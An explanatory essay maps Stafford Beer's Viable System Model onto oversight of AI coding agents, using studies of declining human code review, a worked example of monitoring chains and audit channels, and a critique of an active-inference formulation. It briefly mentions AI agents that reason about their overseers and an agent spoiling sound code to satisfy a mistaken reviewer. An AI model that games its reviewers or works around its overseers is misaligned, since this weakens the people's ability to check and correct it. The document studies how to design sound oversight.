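# Stafford Beer's Viable System Model as a template for layered AI oversight

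## What are the parts of the Viable System Model, and why compare it with AI oversight?

In layered AI oversight, people and AI systems check the work of other AI systems at several levels. Companies have moved towards it because their AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now produce more work than staff can read. The Viable System Model deals with a similar problem in human organisations, where managers have less capacity than the operations they manage. The British management scientist Stafford Beer developed it between the 1950s and the 1980s from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. It describes any organisation that can survive on its own as a set of five regulatory functions, with an audit channel and an alarm channel alongside the ordinary reports.

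Software companies keep the best records of the problem. Programmers submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests each. By the end of the study, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became thinner, with the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a person falling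 from 39% to 21%. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

Public code shows a related pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in fairly popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and AI systems alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. But in the projects where they could compare AI-written and human-written pull requests, the AI-written ones went without review slightly less often (29% against 35%). The larger difference was in who did the reviewing. People alone reviewed 8% of the reviewed AI-written pull requests in those projects, against 25% of the human-written ones.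 About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent.

AI developers have the same trouble with their own code. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic now uses a team of AI agents to review nearly every pull request. This second layer of AI reduces the work of human reviewers, but somebody still has to decide what the agents should pass upwards and how a person would find out that all of them had missed the same fault. The comparison with the Viable System Model is useful because Beer spent thirty years on the corresponding questions about foremen, divisions and boards.

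### Variety and the law of requisite variety

Beer measured complexity by variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can take. He took the measure from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics. A lamp that is either on or off has a variety of 2. Five such lamps have a variety of 32, because each new lamp doubles the number of patterns. Variety grows so fast that it is often easier to count in bits, the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to single out one state. *Brain of the Firm* illustrates this with the alphabet. Five light detectors are enough in principle to tell 26 letters apart, if each detector splits the remaining letters roughly in half, and forty could separate more than a million million patterns. But forty lamps can also produce that many patterns for somebody to deal with.

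Ashby's law of requisite variety connects the two sides. It holds that only variety in a regulator's responses can reduce variety in the outcomes. In its simplest form:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) / V(responses)

Here V is the number of distinct states, a disturbance is anything that pushes the system away from where it should be, and a response is something the regulator can do about it. A table can show the outcomes, with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. The inequality holds if no column contains the same outcome twice, that is, if different disturbances would always lead to different outcomes when the regulator gives the same response.

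For example, suppose eight disturbances each knock a pointer to a different position on a dial numbered 0 to 7. The regulator sees the pointer and can either leave it alone or turn it half way round. If it leaves positions 0 to 3 alone and turns positions 4 to 7, the pointer always ends at 0 to 3, so four outcomes remain. No policy can do better, because with eight disturbances and two responses, one response has to serve at least four disturbances, and by the condition those four end in four different places. A regulator with four responses (turns of zero, two, four and six places) could reduce the outcomes to two, and one with eight could return the pointer to 0 every time. In bits, three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leave two bits of outcome.

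The inequality does not apply when the condition on the table fails. For example, a spring that snaps the pointer back to 0 from any position is a single response with a single outcome. An emergency stop in a factory works the same way, and so would a rule that closed every AI-written pull request unread. Such responses take little effort because they discard the good outcomes along with the bad ones. Even when the condition holds, the law only sets a minimum number of responses, and a regulator with plenty of them can still pick the wrong one.

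Some readers objected that the law is a tautology. Beer replied in *The Viable System Model* (1989) that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong, and that managers constantly act as if this law were false. His answer seems fair. The proof above is a matter of counting, but it is useful because it exposes designs that cannot work, however well people carry them out.

Ashby had a different doubt. He thought the law applied mainly to channels, that is, to how much information can get from one place to another. Beer wanted to apply it to the parts at either end as well, and he argued for this with an example from psychiatry, Ashby's own profession. Psychiatrists have a vast number of names and qualifying terms for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so finer diagnoses do nothing to help manage the illness. AI oversight can easily have the same problem. An AI reviewer may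 write a page of findings on every change, but if the person who receives it can only click "approve" or "reject", the response has a variety of 2.

### Attenuators, amplifiers and the homeostat

A works manager cannot have a separate response for everything that may happen in a steelworks. Beer concluded that the designer of a regulator must reduce the variety of situations it faces, increase the variety of its responses, or do both. He called anything that reduces the variety reaching the regulator an attenuator, such as a summary, filter or rule. Amplifiers, such as delegation and tools, increase the effect of the regulator's own limited variety.

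*Brain of the Firm* contains a fairly detailed design for an attenuator. Each division of a company computes an index of its performance on every activity, for instance the ratio of what it achieves to what it could achieve with its present resources. A computer groups activities with similar indices and compares each new sample with its group. It passes a sample on to the division's managers only if the sample shows a statistically significant change, so they see few routine numbers. A monitoring program that reads every log of a group of AI agents and forwards only the unusual ones does the same job. Both can miss events that don't change the quantity being measured.

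A foreman who applies one of the works manager's decisions to several hundred cases is an amplifier, and so are AI reviewers that apply a team's written standards to every pull request. The AI reviewers are also attenuators, because they reduce a thousand changes to a few warnings. The appendix to Beer's *Diagnosing the System* describes attenuators and amplifiers in general as two sides of the same coin, and which side one sees depends on which direction one follows the loop.

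Beer built the whole model out of loops he called homeostats, in which two parts keep each other in balance. He pictured an industrial operation and its management constantly adjusting to each other, and the operation and its market doing the same. In a rolling mill, a foreman slows the rolls when scrap rises and speeds them up again when it falls. A coding agent and an AI reviewer form a homeostat when the reviewer returns a change with objections and the agent revises it, repeating this until the reviewer has no more objections. Such a loop can work without any diagnosis of what disturbed it. Beer imagined a computer on wheels that has no thermometer but still escapes a burning building, because it leaves when its internal check sums stop coming out right.

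However, balance alone does not prove that regulation is good. Beer's first principle of organisation is that the varieties of management, operations and environment tend to become equal anyway, and that designers should make this happen with the least damage to people and the least cost. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Most of the extra reviewing that people did amounted to clicking a button. The share of pull requests merged stayed about the same, so in that sense the balance held, but human reviewers had fallen behind, and the company kept pace mainly by sending work to AI review instead.

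### The five systems, the audit channel and the alarm

Beer numbered his five functions as Systems 1 to 5. This section explains them using two imaginary organisations, a steelworks that makes rods and a company whose AI agents maintain the software of an online shop. Beer warned against treating the systems as boxes on an organisation chart, noting that senior managers all take part in Systems 3, 4 and 5. One engineer may well perform three of the functions in a morning. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which applies the model to AI agents, likewise stresses that each function must exist in some form, however informal.

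System 1 consists of the operations, the parts that do what the organisation exists to do. In the steelworks these are the melting shop and the rolling mill, each with its own local management and its own suppliers or customers. In the software company one agent, or a small team of agents, looks after the payment code and another the search function. Beer gave such units considerable freedom because, as *Pathways to AGI* puts it, no higher centre can process enough variety to direct every action in detail. Each unit is also a viable system, with its own five functions one level down.

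Units with that much freedom get in each other's way, and System 2 exists to prevent this. It deals with oscillation, in which each unit's reasonable reaction provokes a reaction from the next. Beer described a division that supplies material to several others and runs into difficulties. In an ordinary firm, the other divisions learn of this late and vaguely, so they build up private stocks. The finance department becomes alarmed and intervenes, and soon everyone is maneuvering over supplies. Beer's System 2 would automatically send the changed production figures to every division at the same time, so that each could adjust its own plans. Similarly, two AI agents may edit the same settings file and keep undoing each other's changes, each because its own tests have failed. A shared queue that admits one change at a time and informs the other agents of it is a System 2, since it coordinates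 their changes without dictating what they should build.

Orders come from System 3, which regulates what Beer called the "inside and now". It tries to get a better result from the operations as a whole than the units would achieve separately. In the steelworks, an operations director divides labour, energy and raw steel between the shops and tells them what the company expects this month. In the software company, an orchestrating program assigns tasks to the agents and divides the computing budget between them, under an engineering manager who decides which code each agent may work on. Information reaches System 3 through the line of command and, already filtered, through System 2.

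Both of those routes are limited because routine reports measure error against a fixed notion of normal behaviour, and so leave out events that nobody anticipated. Beer therefore added a third route, the audit channel, which lets System 3 look directly at the operations. He introduced it in *Brain of the Firm* as the parasympathetic channel, a term from neurology, and later called it System 3\* ("Three Star"). He characterised it as sporadic, high-variety intervention in actual operations, with audit as the typical case. "High-variety" means that the inspector takes in far more detail than a report would contain, which is also a reason to do it only occasionally. A director of the steelworks might walk into the mill unannounced and have a batch of finished rods cut open. In the software company, an engineer might pick ten merged changes at random, read the agents' complete logs and rerun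 the tests on a separate machine.

System 4 faces the "outside and future". It studies the whole organisation's environment and prepares the organisation for what may come. The steelworks needs somebody to find out whether builders are about to replace steel rods with another material. The software company needs people, or agents, to test the next version of the underlying language model before the working agents switch to it, and to study new kinds of attack before the company suffers one. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), a paper that tests agents in a factory-building computer game, singles out this planning function as essential to the model. It also notes that efficiency and flexibility tend to come at each other's expense in running any robust system. System 3 broadly represents efficiency, and System 4 flexibility.

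System 5 settles that conflict. It sets policy and determines the organisation's identity, which for Beer meant what business "we" are in and who "we" are. At the steelworks, the board decides whether the firm remains a maker of rods. For the AI agents, a group of people decides what the agents are for and which actions no agent may take, whatever the gain. Beer had seen this function fail. Members of System 5 have usually risen from System 3, and they feel uncomfortable with no clear duty beyond being wise. When something goes wrong in operations, they become absorbed in the problem, which they understand well, and don't return to their own role. If System 4 is also weak, the organisation can only react. Beer likened it to a cat without its higher brain, which still kicks when prodded.

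Systems 2 to 5 of one level make up the metasystem, which regulates the System 1 units of that level. The metasystem is above those units logically, but not necessarily in rank. Beer's example was a school timetable, which is logically above a single class's timetable because it can settle clashes that no class could settle from its own timetable.

The last part is the algedonic signal, named from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It is an alarm or reward signal that can bypass intermediate layers and reach the top. Beer defined algedonic regulation as regulation without analysis, in which the signal indicates that something is very wrong or very good, and the explanation comes later. He mentioned safety devices that switch off a whole plant when a critical quantity passes its limit, without identifying the cause. In the steelworks, a furnace pressure alarm would ring in the works director's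 office as well as on the shop floor. In the software company, a monitoring program that finds customers' passwords in a public file would alert the head of security at once, without waiting for the orchestrating program or the engineering manager. Beer placed a special filter on the line of command for such signals because he feared that System 3, busy balancing the operations, would otherwise absorb the alarm and report upwards only that the balance was holding.

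### A mapping or an analogy?

By Beer's own account, the model began in the British army. For a year from autumn 1947, he ran an experimental unit of 180 soldiers who could not read or write and whom a psychiatrist had classed as psychopathic. The unit struck every visitor as an organic whole, and Beer began to suspect that the same regularities governed individuals, groups and larger bodies. He pursued the idea as a production controller and researcher in the steel industry, and around 1960 he published a model in the language of set theory that mapped the brain on to a company making steel rods. Few people could follow the mathematics, so *Brain of the Firm* (1972) explained the model through the human nervous system. *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) derived it again from first principles, and *Diagnosing the System* (1985) turned it into a handbook, with blank charts for readers to draw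 their own organisations. The model's largest application was to the economy of Chile, from 1971 to 1973.

The nervous system made the model famous and also exposed it to an obvious criticism, that a firm is not a body and that Beer had merely drawn an analogy. Beer rejected this with some heat. An analogy, in his view, is an early stage of scientific work, at which one notices that two things are alike and does not yet know how far the likeness goes. The next stage is to write down a rigorous but simplified description of each system. In such a description many elements of the real thing may correspond to a single element of the model, provided that the relations of interest survive. Mathematicians call this a homomorphism, and Beer gave the condition for addition:

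f(a₁ + a₂) = f(a₁) + f(a₂)

Here f maps the real system to the model, and adding before mapping gives the same result as mapping before adding. Cost accountants rely on something like this when they treat a factory's three shifts as identical. They get usable totals but can't work back from them to a particular shift. If the simplified descriptions of two quite different systems match one to one, the pattern they share is a scientific model of both. Beer compared this to gravity, which covers both apples falling in an orchard and objects falling from a tower in Pisa.

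This explains what a mapping would have to be, but it does not show that the brain and the firm meet the standard. Beer accepted that nobody can prove a model. He pointed instead to the many organisations on which he and others had tried his, where he wrote that the pattern held, though he admitted that no one had kept a systematic archive of those applications. He claimed that his five functions were necessary and sufficient for viability, but allowed that another way of dividing them might have produced a different number. He liked to repeat Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for anyone interested only in the fact that the brain takes up space and lasts through time.

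The remark gives a usable test for AI oversight, because anyone who makes the comparison must name the relation that is supposed to carry over. This is easy for the audit channel. The inspector gets information that has not passed through the inspected unit's own reports, which can be as true of AI agents as of a rolling mill and does not depend on the analogy with nerves. Other relations carry over less well. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer himself called it a weakness of the model that a division of a company has opinions about the company, while a heart has none about the body it serves. He imagined a heart with a little mind of its own, which comes to suspect the liver and the kidneys of treachery. The model has the same weakness when applied to an AI agent that can reason about the people and programs overseeing it.

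## What does a company's stack of AI agents and overseers look like in the model?

In the Viable System Model, each operating unit contains the same five functions as the whole, and so do the units inside it. Each layer of this nesting is called a level of recursion. Beer called the principle the recursive system theorem: in a recursive organisation, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". Only the operating units, which make up System 1, have to repeat the five functions. A planning department may have a head and a budget, but it exists to serve the whole and need not be able to survive on its own.

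In his handbook, Beer showed how to chart the levels, using a corporation with six divisions of six companies each. The corporation is Recursion One and gets one chart, with the divisions as its System 1. At Recursion Two each division gets a chart with its companies as System 1, and at Recursion Three each of the thirty-six companies gets its own. The corporation's industry is Recursion Nought. Each chart treats its embedded units as black boxes, leaving out how they work inside. The corporation's chart therefore doesn't show the companies, and anything it records about a division concerns how the corporation manages that division. Beer suggested that instead of drawing all forty-three charts, it might be enough to chart a typical division or a difficult one.

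In the recorded lecture *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, Beer went through the same exercise for national defence. The army, navy and air force are the System 1 of defence. The army then gets its own chart, with infantry, tanks and artillery as its System 1, and the nesting continues down to sections of soldiers. In another lecture from the course, Beer advised students always to look one level below and one level above the one they were studying. He had complained in *Brain of the Firm* that managers rarely accept that those two levels have the same structure as their own, because differences of rank make them look different.

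### One company at three levels

The figures in this example are invented. The company whose AI agents maintain an online shop's software has four teams, which look after payments, search, the product catalogue and deliveries. Each team has 25 coding agents, a human lead and an AI reviewer. Each agent makes 40 code changes a day, so a team makes 1,000 and the company makes 4,000. Ten people, including the four leads, know the code well enough to judge a change, and each can read 20 changes closely in a day. Together they can read 200 a day, or one in twenty, if they do little else.

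A coding agent may also hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are helper programs that it starts and then stops when they finish. That gives three levels inside the company.

| | An agent | The payments team | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The task, the files it touches, the test machine | Shoppers' payments, banks, the other teams' code | Shoppers, rival shops, suppliers of language models, attackers |
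| System 1 (operations) | Sub-agents that write code and tests | 25 coding agents | Four teams |
| System 2 (coordination) | A lock that stops two sub-agents from editing the same file | A queue that admits one change at a time | Rules for data that passes between teams, and a release calendar |
| System 3 (present control) | The main agent's routine for dividing up the work | The lead and the AI reviewer | The engineering manager and the program that divides the computing budget |
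| System 3\* (audit) | The main agent reruns a sub-agent's test itself | The lead reads a few changes in full, with the agents' logs | An engineer picks merged changes at random from all four teams |
| System 4 (outlook) | A look at which later steps the task will need | Somebody who follows coming changes in the banks' rules | People and agents who test the next language model and study new attacks |
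| System 5 (identity) | The agent's standing instructions | The lead, who settles what the team is for | The group that decides what the agents are for and what none of them may do |

The payments lead appears in three rows because one person can perform several functions. The AI reviewer is in the System 3 row, not the audit row, because it routinely passes or returns every change. It also does System 2 work when it enforces a naming rule that keeps the agents from interfering with each other. Beer drew each unit as a circle for its operations and a square for its management, which contains the unit's Systems 3, 4 and 5. The AI reviewer and the lead therefore go in the payments team's square, and the 25 agents go in the circle.

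The agent's column is the weakest. Its System 4 does very little, and its System 5 is a text written by people outside the agent. A sub-agent that runs for five minutes hardly keeps an identity, so strictly speaking the nesting stops there. But Beer said in the defence lecture that the levels always go down to actual people, because "you don't have organisations of computers". In this company the two lowest levels consist of programs, and people first appear in the management of a team. Beer wasn't quite consistent about this, since in 1989 he had allowed that the theory might deal with entirely inanimate systems such as computer networks. The agent's column can still serve as a checklist, whether or not an agent ought to be viable in the full sense.

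The company's industry, online retail, is one level above the company. The company and its rivals are the industry's System 1 units, and the regulator belongs to its metasystem. Enforcing rules on every shop is System 3 work, and the regulator's inspections are System 3\*. The company and the regulator are both parts of the industry, so drawing the regulator as a larger box around the company would wrongly show the company as part of the regulator.

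### Containment and chains of monitors

The same mistake is even easier to make with AI reviewers. Suppose that the company adds a second AI reviewer to check the first, and a person to check the second. It now has a chain of monitors, and one might count the links and conclude that it has four levels of oversight. The levels of recursion are something else:

Chain of monitors: agent ← reviewer ← second reviewer ← person

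Levels of recursion: agent ⊂ team ⊂ company ⊂ industry

The arrow means "is checked by" and the other sign means "is part of". A team contains its agents, their sub-agents and any management they have, while a reviewer contains none of these. If the company switched the reviewer off, the 25 agents would still be a team, though a badly regulated one.

Beer had a simple criterion for such cases, which was to ask what the system is there to do. A student had listed the people who advise the education minister among the operating units of education, and Beer replied that an advisory body must belong elsewhere, because education doesn't exist to give advice. By the same criterion an AI reviewer can't be a System 1 unit of a company that exists to run a shop. (It could be one in a firm that sells code reviews.)

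The second reviewer's place in the model depends on who assigned it, because System 2 and System 3\* both get their authority from System 3. If the payments lead installs the second reviewer, it joins the first in the team's metasystem. If the engineering manager assigns it to sample the verdicts of all four teams' reviewers, it is part of the company's audit channel, because at the company level a whole team, including its reviewer, counts as operations. Neither arrangement creates a new level, and adding ten more reviewers in sequence wouldn't either.

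The software company could add a level by dividing each team's 25 agents into five groups of five, if each group had its own part of the code to look after and its own means of regulating itself. A program that only watched five agents at a time would be another monitor, not a new level. Chile's nationalised industry gained a level in a similar way. When Beer planned its regulation in 1971, there seemed to be too many sectors for one level to contain, and four branches soon emerged between the sectors and industry as a whole: heavy industry, light industry, consumer industry and material supplies. Beer thought this was probably a political decision, but also sound cybernetics.

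The distinction matters because different levels can find different faults. Suppose that the payments team changes its code to expect prices in pence instead of pounds. The new code is correct, passes the team's tests and is approved by the AI reviewer. A second reviewer confirms that the first applied the team's standards properly. But the catalogue team's code still sends prices in pounds, so the shop charges 40 pence for a £40 coat. More reviewers inside the payments team would probably not have helped if they all judged the change by that team's standards. The company's rules for shared data or its engineering manager might have caught the fault, because it lies between the two teams.

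Beer explained this kind of blindness in terms of language. A metalanguage is a language for discussing another language from outside, and he argued that a division lacks the metalanguage in which the corporation's objectives make sense. For example, the payments team's language can express the question "Does this change meet the payments team's standards?" but not "Do the four teams agree about what a price is?"

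Each monitor added to a chain mostly repeats an earlier check, though a second may well notice a slip that the first missed, especially if the two work differently. Beer also warned about managers who confuse the levels. An engineering manager who starts approving individual payments changes is doing the payments lead's work, and nobody may be looking at how the four teams fit together.

### Who checks the checker?

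Recursion does not by itself end the regress in which every checker needs a checker. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer noted that a system that improves by trial and error searches within limits and by criteria set by a metasystem, which works within a framework that something else must set. Logic would require an infinite series of metasystems, and "we should never finish building it". Beer concluded that people eventually have to adopt one metasystem as the ultimate one, and he admitted that this was illogical.

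He thought ordinary business life showed the same thing. The head of a corporation has the industry above him and the government above that, and one can imagine further levels up to the cosmos. In practice, nobody can influence more than one or two of the levels above, and people normally treat the next level's rewards and rebukes as final.

In the 1989 paper, the levels run down to cells and molecules and up to the planet and the universe, so there is never a last checker. Beer closed each level with its own System 5. He insisted that whichever function settles the system's identity has to close it, however the functions are divided. In Chile he named a System 5 at several levels: the president for the government, the minister of economics for industry, and an undersecretary with a committee for each industrial sector.

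In the software company, closure works roughly like this. If the payments team's AI reviewer is too lenient, the lead corrects it according to the team's purpose. If the lead is the problem, the company's management can step in, and if the whole company is careless with shoppers' money, the regulator can. At each level, somebody has the authority to settle disputes about standards. This doesn't end the regress, but it breaks it into short pieces, each with an identifiable authority. A chain of monitors, by contrast, may end where it does only because the company didn't pay for another monitor.

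Closure determines who decides but doesn't ensure that they decide well. A lead with the final say on payments can be wrong about them for months. Beer also conceded that choosing who makes up System 5 is profoundly difficult. Shareholders, employees and customers would each define "we" differently, and he expected any observer's choice to be somewhat idiosyncratic. A single agent has hardly any closure, because people at the levels above give it its standing instructions and settle any doubts about them.

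Beer also held that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary and that every viable system belongs to an infinite number of chains of levels. His students found this out when they tried to model British Rail. They considered dividing it by station, but that seemed of little use. Dividing it by region worked only for trains that stayed within one region, and dividing it by the path of each train didn't help much either.

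The software company's agents belong to more than one chain too. Their work divides them into four separate teams. But if all 100 agents and the four AI reviewers run on the same supplier's language model, they are also part of that supplier's operations, along with its other customers' agents. On a chart of that second chain, the reviewers sit beside the agents they review, and a fault in a new version of the model could affect both on the same day. The chart of the four teams doesn't show this risk, so anyone designing the company's oversight should draw at least these two chains.

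### An attempt to put the levels into equations

Hallgren (2026), in *A Graph-Theoretic and Active Inference Formulation of the Viable System Model*, restated Beer's five functions in mathematical terms. The organisation becomes a graph, with agents as points and their interactions as lines, and System 1 is a division of that graph into separate groups. The rest comes from active inference, a theory according to which a system survives by keeping a model of the world and reducing the mismatch between that model and what it observes. The measure of mismatch is called free energy:

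F = E[ln q(x) − ln P(y, x)] = D[q(x) ‖ P(x | y)] − ln P(y)

Here y is what a group observes, x is the hidden state of the world behind it, q is the group's current belief about x, and P comes from its model. E is the average over the belief q, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, with zero meaning that they are the same. The payments team might see payments fail (y) and have to work out whether the bank or its own code is at fault (x). The first term after the second equals sign is small if the team draws the right conclusion from what it sees, given its model. The last term is small if its model led it to expect something of the sort. (Hallgren's own expansion has the average of ln P(y | x) in place of ln P(y), which mixes two standard ways of splitting F, but his later equations don't depend on it.)

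Each group reduces its own free energy. System 2 reduces the distance D between what one group believes about its neighbour and what the neighbour believes about itself. If the catalogue team is 90% sure that the payments code expects pounds, while the payments team is 90% sure that it expects pence, then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. D falls to zero when the two teams agree, even if both are equally sure of the wrong answer, so reducing it doesn't ensure that they are right.

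System 3 receives a compressed summary from each group, infers the state of the whole, and steers the groups by making some courses of action more likely than others. System 4 looks for the model that best explains the history of the wider environment. System 5, the identity function, sets the organisation's deepest assumptions and its preferences. Operations run fastest and identity slowest.

The translation is useful because it gives vague words such as "coordination" a definite meaning, but it leaves several questions about levels open. Hallgren describes the model as recursive, yet the equations cover only one level and its metasystem. Each group has a single model and a single free energy, with no Systems 2 to 5 of its own, and the equations don't specify how the free energy of the whole depends on that of the groups. They also take the division into groups as given, although Beer's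 students found that division hard to make. Because groups can't overlap, an agent can't belong to both the payments team and the supplier's operations. System 3 receives only the summaries, so there is no audit channel. Hallgren posits without proof that any complex system needs these five functions to make its problem manageable.

In active inference, preferring an outcome means expecting it, and Hallgren's System 5 chooses its settings to minimise the free energy of the whole. Without some further constraint, it could do this by coming to expect whatever already happens, which makes System 5 the most awkward part of the model for oversight. If a company's shop kept charging 40 pence for a £40 coat, the company could reduce the mismatch by fixing the code or by coming to expect the coat to sell for 40 pence.

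## Can a few people match the variety of many AI agents?

The software company's ten qualified readers can cover only 200 of the agents' 4,000 daily changes, or 5%. Reading everything at the same pace would take 200 people. For the ten to do it alone, each would have to read 400 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. Coverage would fall even with more hiring if the numbers of changes and readers grew as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Fifteen readers would then face 12,400 changes a day and could cover 2.4%.

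Beer assumed that managers are outmatched in this way. In a July 1994 lecture, he told students that they could rank the varieties involved "without actually measuring anything". The environment has more variety than the operation, and the operation has far more than its management. Management doesn't record the eye colour of the person on machine number 6, although eyes may suddenly matter if somebody starts welding nearby. He thought no manager could control everything. On this view, whether 5% coverage is a sign of bad management depends on what happens to the other 95%.

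According to Beer's first principle of organisation, the varieties tend to become equal whether or not anyone plans it. If the software company does nothing, its reviewers may approve changes without reading them, changes may pile up in a queue, or shoppers may find the faults. Each of these restores a balance but harms someone, and the designer's task is to find a less harmful balance.

### The first axiom and its six channels

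Beer's first axiom of management describes where that balance has to come from. In Beer's wording, the "horizontal variety" of the operating units equals the "vertical variety" on six components that hold the organisation together. He drew each unit as a row running from its environment through its operations to its management. Horizontal variety is what the units generate and handle along their own rows, at their own discretion. The rows stand one above another, so the channels that connect and constrain them run vertically. For n units:

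H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ = C₁ + C₂ + S₂ + S₃\* + O + E

Each H is one unit's horizontal variety, and the terms on the right are the amounts that the six channels absorb. The sums are easiest to read in bits, because the numbers of states of independent units multiply, so their bits add.

In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System*, Beer lists the six channels as two command channels (C₁ and C₂), System 2, System 3\*, the loops that link operations with each other (O) and the connections through the environment (E). Users of the model usually take one command channel to carry rules and orders, and the other to carry a bargain in which a unit gets resources in return for agreed results. Popular summaries often treat command as a single channel and count the algedonic signal, an alarm, as one of the six. Beer's list seems better for matching variety, because an alarm reports that the balance has failed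 but does little to absorb the ordinary variety of thousands of changes.

| Channel | The steelworks | The software company |
|---|---|---|
| Command: rules and orders | Safety rules for the furnaces | Permissions that determine which files an agent may change |
| Command: resources | Labour and energy in return for an agreed output | The number of agents and the computing budget of each team |
| System 2 | A production plan that both shops use | Shared standards for code and data |
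| System 3\* | A surprise inspection | People read selected changes in full, with the agents' logs |
| Links between operations | The mill can only roll what the melting shop delivers | One team's tests fail when another team's change breaks its code |
| Links through the environment | Both shops serve the same builders | Shoppers and banks react to the work of all four teams |

Permissions can block a change before it takes effect. Suppose 120 of the 4,000 daily changes affect code that moves money, and the company requires a person to approve each of them. The ten people can read all 120 and have time for 80 others. They still review 5% of all changes, but that 5% now includes the changes that could do the most harm.

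The resource channel is the only one that directly lowers the number of changes. If the engineering manager halves each agent's allowance to 20 changes a day, the company makes 2,000 changes a day and its people can read 10% of them. A company with a production target will not like this option, but Beer told his students that System 3 might have to close a profitable unit because the money would earn more elsewhere. A team is in a similar position if checking its changes takes more effort than the changes are worth.

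Shared standards, which belong to System 2, remove whole classes of fault. Beer's example was a group of companies whose subsidiaries disagree about letterheads, one wanting a staid design and another a jazzy one. He would ask each company's head to nominate someone to a committee, hire a good designer and let them agree on a house style. A common rule for prices would have prevented the mistake over pounds and pence, so no reviewer would have had to look for it.

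In the same lecture, a student suggested that railway signals were a System 2, like the timetable. Beer disagreed, because signals are mandatory and therefore belong to the line of command. By this reasoning, a test that blocks a faulty change from being merged is a command, while a test report that only informs the other teams is coordination. Automated tests can run on all 4,000 changes, which no person can match. But they only find the faults that their author thought to test for, and in this company the agent that wrote the code usually writes the tests too.

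The last two channels need no manager. In a steelworks, a mill may need ten tonnes an hour while its supplier plans to deliver everything on Friday afternoon, so each limits what the other can do. Likewise, when the catalogue team renames a field that the search team relies on, the search team's tests fail and expose the problem. The company can also use its environment deliberately by releasing each change to 1% of shoppers and withdrawing it if failed payments rise. This takes little effort and deals with many faults, but some customers are affected by them first.

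### How human review has changed under AI output

He and colleagues used the company's records of who used AI tools and when to compare each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI. To account for the general trend, they also tracked developers whose AI use did not change in those months. The full data covered 196,212 pull requests, and the main comparison used 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did. Output rose by about 12% on adoption and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level with the amount of use seen in April 2026. Developers chose when to adopt, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

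The findings on review are simpler trends at one company, but they bear more directly on Beer's axiom. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. People reviewed a smaller share of a much larger total. If all the comparisons start in early 2025, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review approve some changes automatically.

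Even so, quality did not visibly collapse. He and colleagues found that the rate of reversals held steady and that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. They call this link between changes and later fixes coarse because they could not see which files each fix changed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 repositories from open-source AI projects in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and again in the three quarters up to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of merged pull requests showed traces of AI use. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, much as they had in 2024. The review rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower,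 but this gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor.

The number of comments changed much more. By June 2026, reviewers left 46% as many comments per 1,000 lines as in early 2024 on pull requests without signs of AI use, and 36% as many on pull requests with them. This only suggests less careful review, because reviewers might also comment less when the code is cleaner. The sharpest contrast came from 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of such accounts' work in 2024 and less than 30% at the lowest point in 2026, although the typical figure was 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone, whether or not they used AI, which suggests that high volume is enough to reduce human review.

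### Who regulates the AI reviewer?

Using an AI reviewer to cover the 3,800 unread changes could still leave people with more to read than they can manage. Suppose it reviews all 4,000 changes made each day, of which 2%, or 80, contain a fault. It flags 64 of these and misses 16. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 3,920 sound changes, or 196. The company's ten people then have 260 flagged changes to check each day but can read only 200, and the 16 missed faults are not among the 260.

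The company could send the objections straight back to the coding agents. That would spare people this work, but an agent may spoil sound code to satisfy a mistaken objection. Either way, the reviewer produces 212 wrong verdicts a day, so while it amplifies its human supervisors' variety, it also adds new variety that somebody must regulate. If a second AI reviewer takes on this job, it produces 4,000 more verdicts, which somebody must regulate too.

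People at AI companies describe something like this. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first one's output. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, wrote that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world", and that he barely looks at raw code himself. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review is no substitute for human understanding unless someone can prove it is adequate, and that people must also understand the code of any system built to control AI.

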